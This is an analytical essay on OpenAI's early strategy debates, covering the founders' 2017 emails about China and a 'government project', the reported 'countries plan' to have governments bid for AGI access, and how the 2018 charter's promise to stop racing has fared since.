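Together, the two fears make the best case that China was a real reason for the change. Sutskever had argued on July 12 that hardware determines which breakthroughs are possible, and that given enough of it, researchers would find the right algorithms. If he was right, a government that got OpenAI's algorithms and had more processors could soon be ahead. OpenAI would then need an advantage that nobody could copy from a paper, such as exclusive access to a new chip, and a for-profit that made hardware would be a sensible response. But Sutskever had proposed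 exclusive access to Cerebras's chips nine days before Musk's email, and the competitors whose GPUs he had counted were Google and Facebook.

Musk may have used China as a convenient argument for a change he already wanted. The dates suggest that he already wanted the change, but not that China was a pretext. He had questioned the nonprofit structure as early as November 2015, when he told Altman that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. By July 13, 2017, all three men on the July thread had agreed that the nonprofit structure might have to be abandoned.

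Musk had nobody to convince, though. People use convenient arguments to persuade those who disagree with them, and Brockman and Sutskever were already designing the company. Musk would hardly have written "maybe" if he had been trying to win them over. A donor or a government official might have needed persuading, but neither received this email.

The most likely explanation is that Musk read an alarming article in the middle of the night, sincerely thought that China would try to get OpenAI's work, and added this to the reasons he already had. If The New York Times had not run the story, OpenAI would almost certainly have gone on designing the same for-profit. Only Brockman's third step might be missing, since it appears in no earlier published message.

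### How can anyone steal what OpenAI gives away?

Musk's worry that China would use OpenAI's work looks odd, because OpenAI was still publishing much of its research. In the update of July 20, the day before Musk expressed that worry, Sutskever reported that DeepMind, OpenAI's chief rival, had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to get its "parkour" results, in which simulated bodies learn to move around obstacles. He linked to OpenAI's blog post about the algorithm and listed the news among the week's achievements.

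The founders had discussed this problem in January 2016, after Hassabis warned Musk against giving AI away. Hassabis linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread.

Sutskever replied with a short version of the essay's argument. It assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to ones far beyond any human's. It also assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If a laboratory publishes everything, everyone has the same knowledge, and the advantage passes to whoever has the most hardware. Someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware can then skip the work on safety and finish first, and after a hard takeoff nobody has time to correct the result.

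This was why Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become less open later. He said the "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was definitely right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

Brockman took a similar position that March in a draft answer for a Wired fact checker. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. Musk approved the draft too.

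By July 2017, all three men on the thread had accepted that OpenAI would be open at first and more closed later. This removes most of the contradiction between publishing research and worrying about its theft. A laboratory's methods become worth stealing once it stops publishing them, and there is more to steal as it gets closer to AGI. Musk's sentence makes sense if "what we develop" meant the system OpenAI hoped to have one day rather than that month's algorithm.

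Hassabis objected that early openness could be dangerous as well, and papers published in 2017 would help a Chinese laboratory as much as they helped DeepMind. If Musk had thought the danger immediate, the simplest remedy would have been to stop publishing, but neither he nor Brockman proposed that in the public part of the exchange. A for-profit could have helped indirectly, though nobody on the thread made that argument either. A company can keep secrets more easily than a charity that declared in its founding certificate that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit where applicable".

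China also did not prompt the founders' decision in 2016 that OpenAI would one day be less open. That decision followed a warning from the head of DeepMind. In his email, Sutskever referred to "someone unscrupulous" without specifying a nationality.

### What "government project" could have meant

Brockman wrote the phrase once, and no published reply addresses it. The phrase is the only place in these messages where a founder gives a government a role in building AGI, rather than in regulating it or receiving advice about it.

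The other two steps are kinds of organization that OpenAI was or would become. If the third is too, it means that OpenAI's work would eventually become a project that a government ran or paid for, like the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the name "Manhattan Project" in 2015 for a private laboratory, but Brockman wrote "government".

Brockman may have meant something looser. He gave the nonprofit an end date and the for-profit only a starting date, so he may have expected the company to continue and work for a government under contract. Everyone on the thread would have been familiar with this arrangement, because Musk's SpaceX was a private company that flew cargo for NASA.

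He also did not name a government. The United States is by far the most likely, since OpenAI was an American organization and he was answering an email about China. His words could also describe a project shared by several countries. Nine days earlier, Sutskever had compared AI hardware to a particle accelerator, which groups of governments do pay for, but he was only making a point about the need for fast computers.

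Even if Brockman meant the American government, it is unclear why he included it. He may have wanted its money, if AGI was going to take up to $10 billion in hardware. He may have wanted its protection, because a government can classify research and vet the people who do it, though the Manhattan Project did both and Soviet spies still got its secrets. Or he may have thought that no private company should own something as powerful as AGI. The email he was answering makes protection slightly more likely than the other two reasons. But "We think the path must be" sounds like an outline that he and Sutskever had already discussed, perhaps before they saw the article.

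The question marks follow the word "when", so read literally, Brockman doubted the date and not the step itself. That reading relies heavily on the word "must" in a quick email. The same "must" applied to the for-profit planned for 2018, yet in January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". The for-profit legally came into existence that September, according to OpenAI (2025), but with capped returns and without the Cerebras merger.

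The founders' behavior over the next two months is better evidence than the grammar. They spent August and September arguing about who would control AGI, but nobody in the published messages suggested a government project, which would have been one obvious answer. Musk's September proposal allowed for a board of sixteen people "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He wanted members who understood technology and had strong morals, and he reserved seats for investors but none for any government. A week later, Brockman and Sutskever objected that Musk could become a dictator and asked for "some other structure", but they did not mention the third step of their own outline.

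"Government project" was therefore probably a placeholder for a distant stage that the founders had not thought through. The phrase shows that in 2017 Brockman believed AGI might end up in a government's hands and was willing to include this in the plan. It is much weaker evidence that he wanted America to race China, which he does not say in the public parts of the email. Nothing in the published exchange connects Altman's reported meetings with officials that year to Brockman's outline.

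### The exchange in court

OpenAI has used the exchange mainly as evidence about Musk and the for-profit. Its December 2024 post summarized Brockman's reply as agreement that the path from 2018 would need to be a for-profit with hardware. The summary leaves out the third step, which appears in the reproduced email.

The counterclaims that OpenAI filed in April 2025 go further. In one sentence of the 100-page document, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that China's "evident intent" to do whatever it takes to obtain the company's work, as Musk suggested, "favored a determination" to change course. Musk had been much more tentative. He guessed at China's intentions after reading an article and wrote that they were "maybe another reason". The lawyers left out "maybe" and "another", which show how little weight he put on China.

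The same filing quotes Sutskever's January 2016 email and Musk's agreement with it to show that the founders had never promised to release everything. Musk accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise, among others. Neither passage is an argument about competition between countries.

By the time of the trial, China had almost disappeared from the story. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury in his opening statement that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google. This fits the rest of the correspondence better than the sentence in the counterclaims does, though Savitt was also trying to convince jurors that Musk had never cared much about the nonprofit.

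Savitt showed jurors the July emails on April 29 while questioning Musk. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) said they showed that Musk felt a need to "change course" to keep up with business demands. The article mentions the free Teslas, and reports that the courtroom laughed when Musk said he had paid full price for them, but it doesn't mention China or the government project.

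## Reported attempts in 2017 to raise money from governments

Brockman wrote "government project" in July 2017 without saying which government he meant or what it would pay for. An investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026, describes two plans from that period to get money from governments. Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China was already building AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI let world powers, including China, bid against each other for its technology.

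Neither episode appears in the disclosed messages. The account below relies on other outlets' coverage of the investigation and on interviews with Farrow and Marantz, not on the article itself, so the participants' words are second-hand. The outlets differ on some details.

### The meetings with intelligence officials

According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, from 2017 onwards Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding for the United States to keep up with China. He answered "I've heard things" when the officials pressed him for a source.

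Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that Altman made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Intelligence officials looked into the claims and found no evidence of such a project. One official later told The New Yorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

In Landymore's version, an official who investigated the claim concluded that Altman had made it up. Kanchwala reports only that officials found no evidence, which is a weaker finding. A Chinese project could have been secret, as the original Manhattan Project was, and Altman could have been repeating a rumour that he believed. Still, intelligence officials were better placed than almost anyone to find such a project, and Altman had offered to prove that it existed.

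Altman may have been exaggerating something real, such as China's 2017 AI plan, which could loosely be called a Manhattan Project. But the plan was public, so he could have cited it in answer to the officials' question. "I've heard things" sounds more like gossip or a private source. The coverage doesn't give the months of the meetings, so he may also have started making the claim before the plan came out.

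Neither Landymore nor Kanchwala reports any response from Altman to the allegation. He presumably had the chance to respond, since Farrow said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the two reporters had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times.

The evidence for these meetings is thin. It consists of unnamed officials' memories of conversations that began some nine years earlier, and nobody has published a memo or an email from the time. People might recall "I've heard things" accurately because it is short and memorable, but lines like that also tend to get neater with retelling. The "sales pitch" remark is one official's opinion about Altman's motive. An official looking back from 2026, when Altman is famous and his honesty is in dispute, might also remember being more sceptical than he or she was at the time.

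The account does fit how Altman reportedly spoke to other people. According to Kanchwala, he stressed urgency and national competition when talking to government officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination when talking to audiences worried about safety. Most people who raise money change their emphasis like this, and it isn't dishonest in itself. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman constantly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, with China in the place of the Nazis when the context was national security and Google when it was business. When Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, the competitor was Google.

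If the officials remember correctly, Altman was privately arguing for an American race against China in 2017, years before 2024. Their recollections don't show whether he believed the argument at the time.

### The "countries plan"

The other episode began in 2017, when Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, presented ways for the world to avoid an AI arms race. Landymore writes that Hedley suggested an international body for cooperating on safety, while Kanchwala writes that Hedley suggested partnerships between AI laboratories.

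Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI make money by getting governments, including China's and Russia's, to compete with each other, possibly in a bidding war, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. The proposal became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan".

Hedley understood Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" This is Hedley's reconstruction and may be unfair to Brockman. It is also unclear what "worked" means here. The idea may have been that AGI would be safest if rival powers all had it, since several countries have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945. But no company ever auctioned nuclear weapons, and the governments that had them tried hard to stop others from getting them.

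Hedley also said OpenAI's leaders did not dispute that they were discussing "potentially the most destructive technology ever invented". Hedley summed up the rest of the premise as "what if we sold it to Putin?" A junior researcher who attended a meeting about the plan remembered thinking it was completely insane.

Kevin Roose gave a fuller version in a September 2026 article in The Atlantic, based on research for a book. He had interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat records, according to *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a summary of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In this version, OpenAI's managers first imagined an international consortium whose members would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks. Five people familiar with the discussions told Roose that the idea changed, and that OpenAI came to consider having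 countries such as the United States, China and Russia put up money and compete for priority in using AGI. Musk was withdrawing at the time, and OpenAI needed a new source of funds.

Roose's sources named Sutskever as well as Brockman. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's retelling of the article for a Chinese business site, says the two men thought AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and spend the money on building it. The same expectation could explain the "government project" in Brockman's outline, though none of the coverage connects the two. One person who heard the pitch compared it to a wild start-up idea whose last step is that governments pay the bill.

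The reasoning is flawed because a bidding war needs a seller who is free to sell to any bidder, and Brockman and Sutskever reportedly started from the belief that OpenAI would not stay free. If the American government could take AGI from OpenAI, it had no need to outbid Russia. It could forbid an American organization to sell to Russia, as it already did with many weapons and sensitive technologies. China and Russia would then have been paying in advance for a sale that the American government could cancel.

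### Clark's "prisoner's dilemma"

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director when its leaders discussed the plan, and later co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. PC Gamer quotes him calling the plan "a prisoner’s dilemma" in which every country would have to pay OpenAI. He added that this made it "kind of dangerous" for a country to refuse.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. In the countries plan, governments replace the suspects, and paying OpenAI replaces confessing.

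As an example with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI charges each government 4 for access to AGI. If only one government has access, that access is worth 10 to it, and its rival loses 10 by falling behind. If both have access, neither has an advantage. If neither has access, nothing changes.

| Illustrative payoffs | Government B pays | Government B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Government A pays | A: −4, B: −4, OpenAI: +8 | A: +6, B: −10, OpenAI: +4 |
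| Government A refuses | A: −10, B: +6, OpenAI: +4 | A: 0, B: 0, OpenAI: 0 |

If B refuses, A gets 6 by paying and 0 by refusing. If B pays, A loses 4 by paying and 10 by refusing. Paying is better in both cases, so A pays, and B pays for the same reasons. Each ends up at −4 with no lead over the other, although both would have been at 0 if they had refused. OpenAI gains the 8 that they lose together.

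Clark's second remark corresponds to the −10. Refusing is dangerous for a government only because OpenAI would then sell to the other one. Both governments are at 0 before OpenAI makes the offer, so OpenAI would be charging them for protection from a danger that its own offer created.

The price of 4 is also low. With these numbers, each government would rather pay than refuse at any price below 10, so OpenAI could collect almost 20 from the two.

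An auction with a single winner would be even worse for the governments. The winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 10, so each would keep bidding until the price was close to the difference of 20. The winner would then be left with about −10, the same as the loser, and OpenAI would again have almost 20. Clark described every country having to pay, while other accounts describe a sale to the highest bidder, which would leave one country with a monopoly.

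Unlike the two suspects, real governments can talk to each other, and they could agree that neither will buy. Hedley's international body might have helped with that, although a government could secretly break such an agreement. Governments can also doubt that OpenAI will deliver AGI, which both governments in the table are sure it will. If each thought there was only a 10% chance of that, access would be worth 1 instead of 10, and neither would pay more than 1. OpenAI was still short of processors in 2017, so a sceptical finance ministry might have put the chance much lower than 10%.

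Altman's reported claim to the intelligence officials would have put similar pressure on a single buyer, the United States. If China was already building AGI, the United States would fall behind by refusing to pay, even if OpenAI never spoke to anyone in Beijing. The pitch could work only if officials believed the Chinese project existed, which may be why they asked for evidence.

### How the plan ended, and OpenAI's denial

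Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who went on to lead Anthropic, was one of the plan's opponents. In December 2017 he emailed his objections to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. According to 龙, he argued that the plan would intensify an arms race instead of reducing it, could lead to human rights atrocities, and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to 量子位, he also warned that OpenAI could lose control over how countries used AGI, and asked how it could claim to serve all of humanity once it was selling future access.

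This email is the best evidence that the discussion was serious. Amodei wrote it at the time, three years before he left OpenAI, so the later feud between OpenAI and Anthropic can't have influenced it. He is unlikely to have sent executives a list of moral objections to a passing remark. He also denied that the plan would reduce the arms race, so somebody had probably argued in its favour that it would.

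The investigation and Roose's article give different reasons why the plan ended. Landymore reports that OpenAI dropped it months later, after some employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer writes only that employees "discussed" quitting, but Farrow also spoke of threats in his radio interview. Hedley thought that losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the possibility of causing a war between great powers. According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, OpenAI shelved the plan because Microsoft became a funder.

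Both reasons could be true. Microsoft did not invest its $1 billion until 2019, which is rather late to explain why OpenAI gave up the plan after some months. Perhaps the staff revolt stopped work on the plan and Microsoft's money removed any reason to resume it. The difference matters for judging the leaders, because if Microsoft was the main cause, they gave up the plan because they no longer needed it, not because Amodei or Hedley had persuaded them.

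OpenAI denies that it ever seriously considered such a plan. According to PC Gamer, the company called the investigation's description "ridiculous" and told The New Yorker that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations. Marantz told WNYC Studios that one of OpenAI's defences was that it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. In September, a spokesperson gave The Atlantic a slightly different answer, saying that the company had briefly considered turning OpenAI into an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

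OpenAI therefore agrees that it discussed some kind of international project, and the dispute is about money and competition. Roose's account could reconcile the two sides. If a proposed consortium slowly turned into a contest for priority, it could have looked like cooperation to the people who proposed it and like an auction to those who heard the later version. "Selling AGI" is also ambiguous. A country that pays to be first in line has not bought AGI itself, so OpenAI's denial could be literally true even if Roose's five sources are right.

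### How far to trust the reporting

The evidence for the countries plan is much stronger than the evidence for the meetings with intelligence officials. Hedley and Clark spoke under their own names. Farrow and Marantz reviewed documents from the time and concluded that the plan was real and popular with executives, though outsiders can't check their interpretation. Roose had five sources and Amodei's email. The lawsuit would probably not have revealed that email, because the email's known recipients were OpenAI executives and Musk was leaving.

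Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan for a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He was surprised that OpenAI would have been willing to sell to China and Russia. This was hearsay from someone OpenAI had recently fired, but it shows that former staff were telling much the same story about two years before The New Yorker published it.

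Slightly before The New Yorker, The Wall Street Journal also reported that Brockman had floated a fundraising plan that included selling AGI, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*.

The four reports are not independent, because all of them drew on people who had worked at OpenAI, and some of the same people may have spoken to several reporters. Clark and Amodei work for OpenAI's closest competitor and have a commercial interest in making OpenAI's founders look reckless. The sources may also misremember events, and especially their wording. Clark may have seen the plan as a "prisoner's dilemma" in 2017, or he may have come to describe it that way later.

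Farrow and Marantz told WNYC Studios that they spent months investigating lurid claims that Altman's rivals were spreading about his private life, and found no evidence for them. This is a reason to think that they checked the countries plan too. The interviewer was their own editor, David Remnick, so he probably did not test their reporting very hard.

OpenAI's leaders almost certainly discussed having several governments take part in building AGI, since OpenAI admits this. They probably also discussed making those governments compete to pay for it. It is much less clear how close they came to doing this, and none of these accounts describes them approaching the Chinese or Russian government.

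### Could China be both a threat and a customer?

Altman reportedly pitched China as the enemy that America had to keep up with, but China was also a possible source of money in the countries plan. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) treated the plan as a national security concern, and an intelligence official who heard about both the pitch and the plan would understandably see it that way.

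Altman reportedly described the threat, while Brockman and Sutskever reportedly worked out the sale, so the two proposals may not show a contradiction in any one person's position. But Hedley's remark about what mattered to Altman suggests that Altman had a say in whether the plan went ahead. If so, he was at least willing to consider selling AGI to China, possibly in the same year that he was warning officials about a supposed Chinese project.

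Someone could sincerely hold both positions if they believed the main danger was any one power controlling AGI alone. They would fear a secret Chinese project because China might become the only owner, and welcome a shared project that included China because it would have no single owner. Altman said something like this in OpenAI's early days. Occupy SF's *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP*, a repost and so a weak source, quotes him asking how anyone could choose a single owner, with Google, the American government, the Chinese government and ISIS as his examples. He did not treat the American government as the obvious choice. Brockman and Sutskever used the same reasoning against Musk in September 2017.

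This view supports the consortium that OpenAI's managers reportedly began with, and it would also support giving AGI to several countries for free. It does not support an auction, because giving priority to the highest bidder would put the richest or most frightened government ahead of the others and help create the single owner that someone with this view feared.

Musk had predicted in July that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. If China was going to get AGI anyway, by theft or by building it, one could argue that selling it access would do little extra harm and would pay for research. But the Americans would then have no reason to pay a high price to keep AGI from China, which would undermine the bidding war.

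OpenAI's need for money explains China's roles as both rival and possible bidder with fewer assumptions. OpenAI needed far more money for hardware, and it was losing its main donor. A Chinese project gave Washington a reason to fund OpenAI, and a Chinese bid would have given it another. Altman may still have been sincere about the threat, because people who need money often believe their own pitch.

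A better test is whether Altman mentioned the Chinese project to people he wasn't asking to fund a project to match it. Musk was an obvious person to tell, since he was worried about China himself that July. None of Altman's published messages to him mentions such a project. They might have discussed it by phone, but Altman did write to Musk about Google and DeepMind, so the lack of any mention is some evidence that he didn't sincerely believe in it. The officials might have settled the question by asking Altman whether OpenAI would ever take China's money, but nothing in the coverage suggests that they knew about the countries plan.

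## The January 2018 email against racing and the 2018 charter

In January 2018 OpenAI was still looking for money. On January 31, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without immediate and dramatic action. Brockman replied just before 11 that night. Most of his email is a plan for growth, but it also contains the clearest refusal to race in any of the founders' published messages.

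### Brockman's reply to Musk

Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to "change trajectory". He wanted custom hardware, a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Those people were somewhat interested in donating and very interested in investing.

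Brockman then called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and listed four ways to keep it. OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. It should put more effort into safety, unlike other institutions whose safety work Musk had apparently dismissed as a "fig leaf". It should give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because he often heard that governments mistrusted recommendations from companies, including one whose name OpenAI blacked out. And researchers should see it as a place that did public good and kept others honest by its example.

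Brockman rejected racing in the email's point about safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, so OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. It was trying to build safe AGI, but was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

"Better red than dead" is a Cold War slogan meaning that living under communist rule would be better than dying in a nuclear war. People associated it with supporters of nuclear disarmament, and anti-communists reversed it to "better dead than red". The British philosopher Bertrand Russell defended the idea in the late 1950s. He thought that communist domination would be horrible but, unlike extinction, would eventually pass.

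The slogan only ranks two bad outcomes. Someone can accept the ranking and still race if they think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI built by OpenAI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If OpenAI races as hard as it can, there is a 30% chance that somebody's AI kills everyone. If that doesn't happen, OpenAI has a 70% chance of winning. If OpenAI holds back, those chances fall to 10% and 50%.

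| Value of a safe victory for the rival | Expected value if OpenAI races | Expected value if OpenAI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (a decent rival) | 65.8 | 81.0 |
| 10 (a tyrannical rival) | 51.1 | 49.5 |

With these numbers, holding back is better whenever the rival's victory is worth more than about 17, so whether to hold back depends on which rival Brockman had in mind.

### Losing to China, or losing to anyone

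He may have been thinking of China. It has a communist government, and he had agreed with Musk about China's intentions six months earlier. His point about advising governments also comes directly after the slogan.

The rest of the email suggests that Brockman meant any rival. He was answering a complaint about Google, and he didn't mention China. He compared OpenAI's results with those of DeepMind, Google, Facebook and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the copy in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he also remarks that Hassabis created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI removed that remark from its own copy. The institutions with a fig leaf of safety work were presumably AI laboratories too. He put the slogan in quotation marks, as people often do with a borrowed phrase, and his explanation of it mentions the end of the world but no country. Earlier in the email, he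 used the word "superpower" to mean that OpenAI's mission would become a great strength as AGI approached, not to refer to a state.

The most natural reading is therefore that OpenAI should lose to anyone rather than risk everybody's life in a close race. Read literally, "anyone" includes China. But Brockman could have made an exception for a government he considered tyrannical, as in the second row of the table, without contradicting the slogan. It's unclear from the email whether he would have. A passage just before the "Moral high ground" heading is blacked out, and no published reply from Musk addresses the slogan.

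One could also read the whole passage as public relations, since Brockman wanted to "communicate" an outlook and thought of the moral high ground as a tool. But even someone who sincerely holds such an outlook has a good reason to announce it. If other laboratories believe that OpenAI won't cut corners to beat them, they have less reason to cut corners themselves. Cold War critics of the slogan worried about the opposite effect, that a government known to prefer surrender to war would invite threats. A laboratory might likewise speed up if it knew OpenAI would give way.

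The comparison with nuclear war also fails in one respect. A country that surrendered could expect to avoid the war, but a laboratory that drops out of a race does nothing to stop its rival from building an unsafe AGI. If the rival built one, the world could face both communist rule and destruction.

### The charter of April 2018

OpenAI's charter, a short statement of its principles for pursuing its mission, includes a condition to address this problem. Altman sent Musk a draft on April 2, 2018, about six weeks after Musk left the board, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." By then he thought OpenAI had little chance against Google, so he probably didn't think a promise about the last stage of a race was worth arguing over.

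In the draft, OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project, but only if that project was "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

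The charter still allowed OpenAI to race until then. It also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI thought advocating safety would not be enough. There is a reasonable case for combining the two commitments, since a laboratory with a long lead has time to slow down near the end. But every laboratory can reason this way, and if they all speed up early to be careful later, they may well reach the last stage close together, with no time to slow down.

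OpenAI published the charter on April 9. The promise in the copy on OpenAI's website in June 2026 matches the draft except for a few hyphens and the word "two" in place of the numeral. The page is undated, so OpenAI may have made small edits since 2018. The page also has a new introduction, which describes the charter as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from people inside and outside the company.

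The only significant difference is the definition of AGI. The draft defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". The published definition leaves out "creative", so it also covers routine and manual work. A system that outdid most scientists and designers but couldn't do most other jobs might have counted as AGI under the draft but not under the published text. This affects the promise, because judging whether a project is two years from AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

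The promise may not have been any of the four founders' idea. Tech Brew, covering The New Yorker's investigation, reported that Dario Amodei's notes show him advocating a "merge and assist" clause for the charter. Altman was willing to send the clause to Musk and publish it, but that is weaker evidence of his own views than proposing it would have been.

### Would a Chinese state laboratory qualify?

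If OpenAI learned that a laboratory run by the Chinese government was about two years from AGI, the charter would not exclude it for being foreign or state-run, because OpenAI wrote only "project".

Being about two years away might not be close enough. If OpenAI thought the laboratory was as likely to succeed before the two-year mark as after it, the chance of success within two years would be 50%, just short of better than even. A 60% chance would meet the typical trigger, but the laboratory would also have to be ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI gave itself a 70% chance over the same two years, it could argue that the promise did not apply.

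The laboratory would then have to convince OpenAI that it was careful. It could let outsiders examine its safety tests, or show that it had delayed a system that failed them. A secret military project might be just as careful, but OpenAI would have no way of knowing.

"Value-aligned" is the hardest condition because OpenAI did not define it. The best guide is the charter's commitment to use AGI for the benefit of all and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". AGI under the sole control of a one-party state would almost certainly fail that test. Nationality alone would not decide the matter, since sole control by the American government might fail too, and a Chinese laboratory that shared control with other countries might pass. An ordinary state laboratory in China probably would not qualify.

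OpenAI would then be free to keep competing, though the charter would not require it to. Brockman's email is stricter in this case. The "red" in his slogan means something very close to a careful laboratory working for an authoritarian government. He did not want to risk destroying the world in a close race, and he made no exception for a winner with bad values.

OpenAI would make the decision itself, because the charter provides for no outside judge. Words such as "typical" and "might" are open to interpretation, and with a great deal of money at stake, OpenAI would be tempted to put its rival's chances below 50% or to find the rival's safety work inadequate. The laboratory would also have to want the help. Even then, the American government could use export controls to forbid OpenAI to assist it, and OpenAI could then keep only its promise to stop competing.

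According to Tech Brew, the clause was Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. It is unclear whether that veto remained in force after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

### Did Brockman change his mind?

In July 2017 Brockman agreed with Musk about China and planned a for-profit, followed at some point by a government project. In January 2018 he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. He had changed his mind about the for-profit, or at least given up on it for the time being, probably because the talks with Musk about it had collapsed in September. China probably had little to do with his change of plan.

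He had much less to retract on racing, because he had not called for beating China to AGI in the published part of his July email. Guarding against theft is consistent with refusing to run a reckless race.

The role he gave governments did shrink, from running or funding a project to receiving advice. This may not mean much, because his January plan covered the next three years, while the government project had no date. The advice would also have been hard to call unbiased if, as The New Yorker's sources say, Altman was telling intelligence officials at the time about an unproven Chinese AGI project.

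A warning from Amodei may have changed Brockman's view of competition between countries. In December 2017 Amodei told him that the bidding plan would make an arms race worse, and Brockman sent his email against racing within about two months. No published document connects the two.

Brockman's purpose in January was also different, because he wanted to keep Musk, who had just threatened to reduce his involvement to "near zero". Talk of safety and of humanity's interests might have appealed to a donor who had long warned about AI. But Musk was demanding that OpenAI catch up with Google, and Achiam, who heard him speak to the staff a few weeks later, thought he wanted to race. Telling him that OpenAI would rather lose than race to the wire was an odd way to win him over, which makes it more likely that Brockman meant it.

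Brockman most likely held both views. In both emails he wanted OpenAI to have its own hardware, and in January he added a limit on the risks it should take to win. OpenAI's charter combined ambition and restraint in much the same way. Restraint required little sacrifice in early 2018, when OpenAI was behind Google and nobody was close to AGI, so the email is poor evidence of what Brockman would do if a rival were just ahead of him.

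### Does OpenAI still stand by the promise?

OpenAI still formally recognizes the charter. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit still controls it. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar commitment.

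Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring, took this as a renewal of the promise to stop and assist. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". OpenAI had not mentioned the charter in its original proposal of December 2024. The group also pointed out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

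In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing. The closest he came was to expect periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI would then pause and carry on, whereas under the charter it would give up the lead to someone else. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work. Neither text withdraws the charter, though Tech Brew reported that insiders thought the charter no longer guided the company's behavior.

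In September 2026 the worry about a late race returned. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly supported it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. OpenAI did not present this cooperation among competitors as the charter's promise taking effect.

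It also exposed a legal problem. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the plaintiffs treat that as evidence of intent. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, and in the charter OpenAI expects to settle the terms of its withdrawal by agreement. OpenAI could avoid some of this risk by stopping on its own, but helping the rival would still require some kind of deal.

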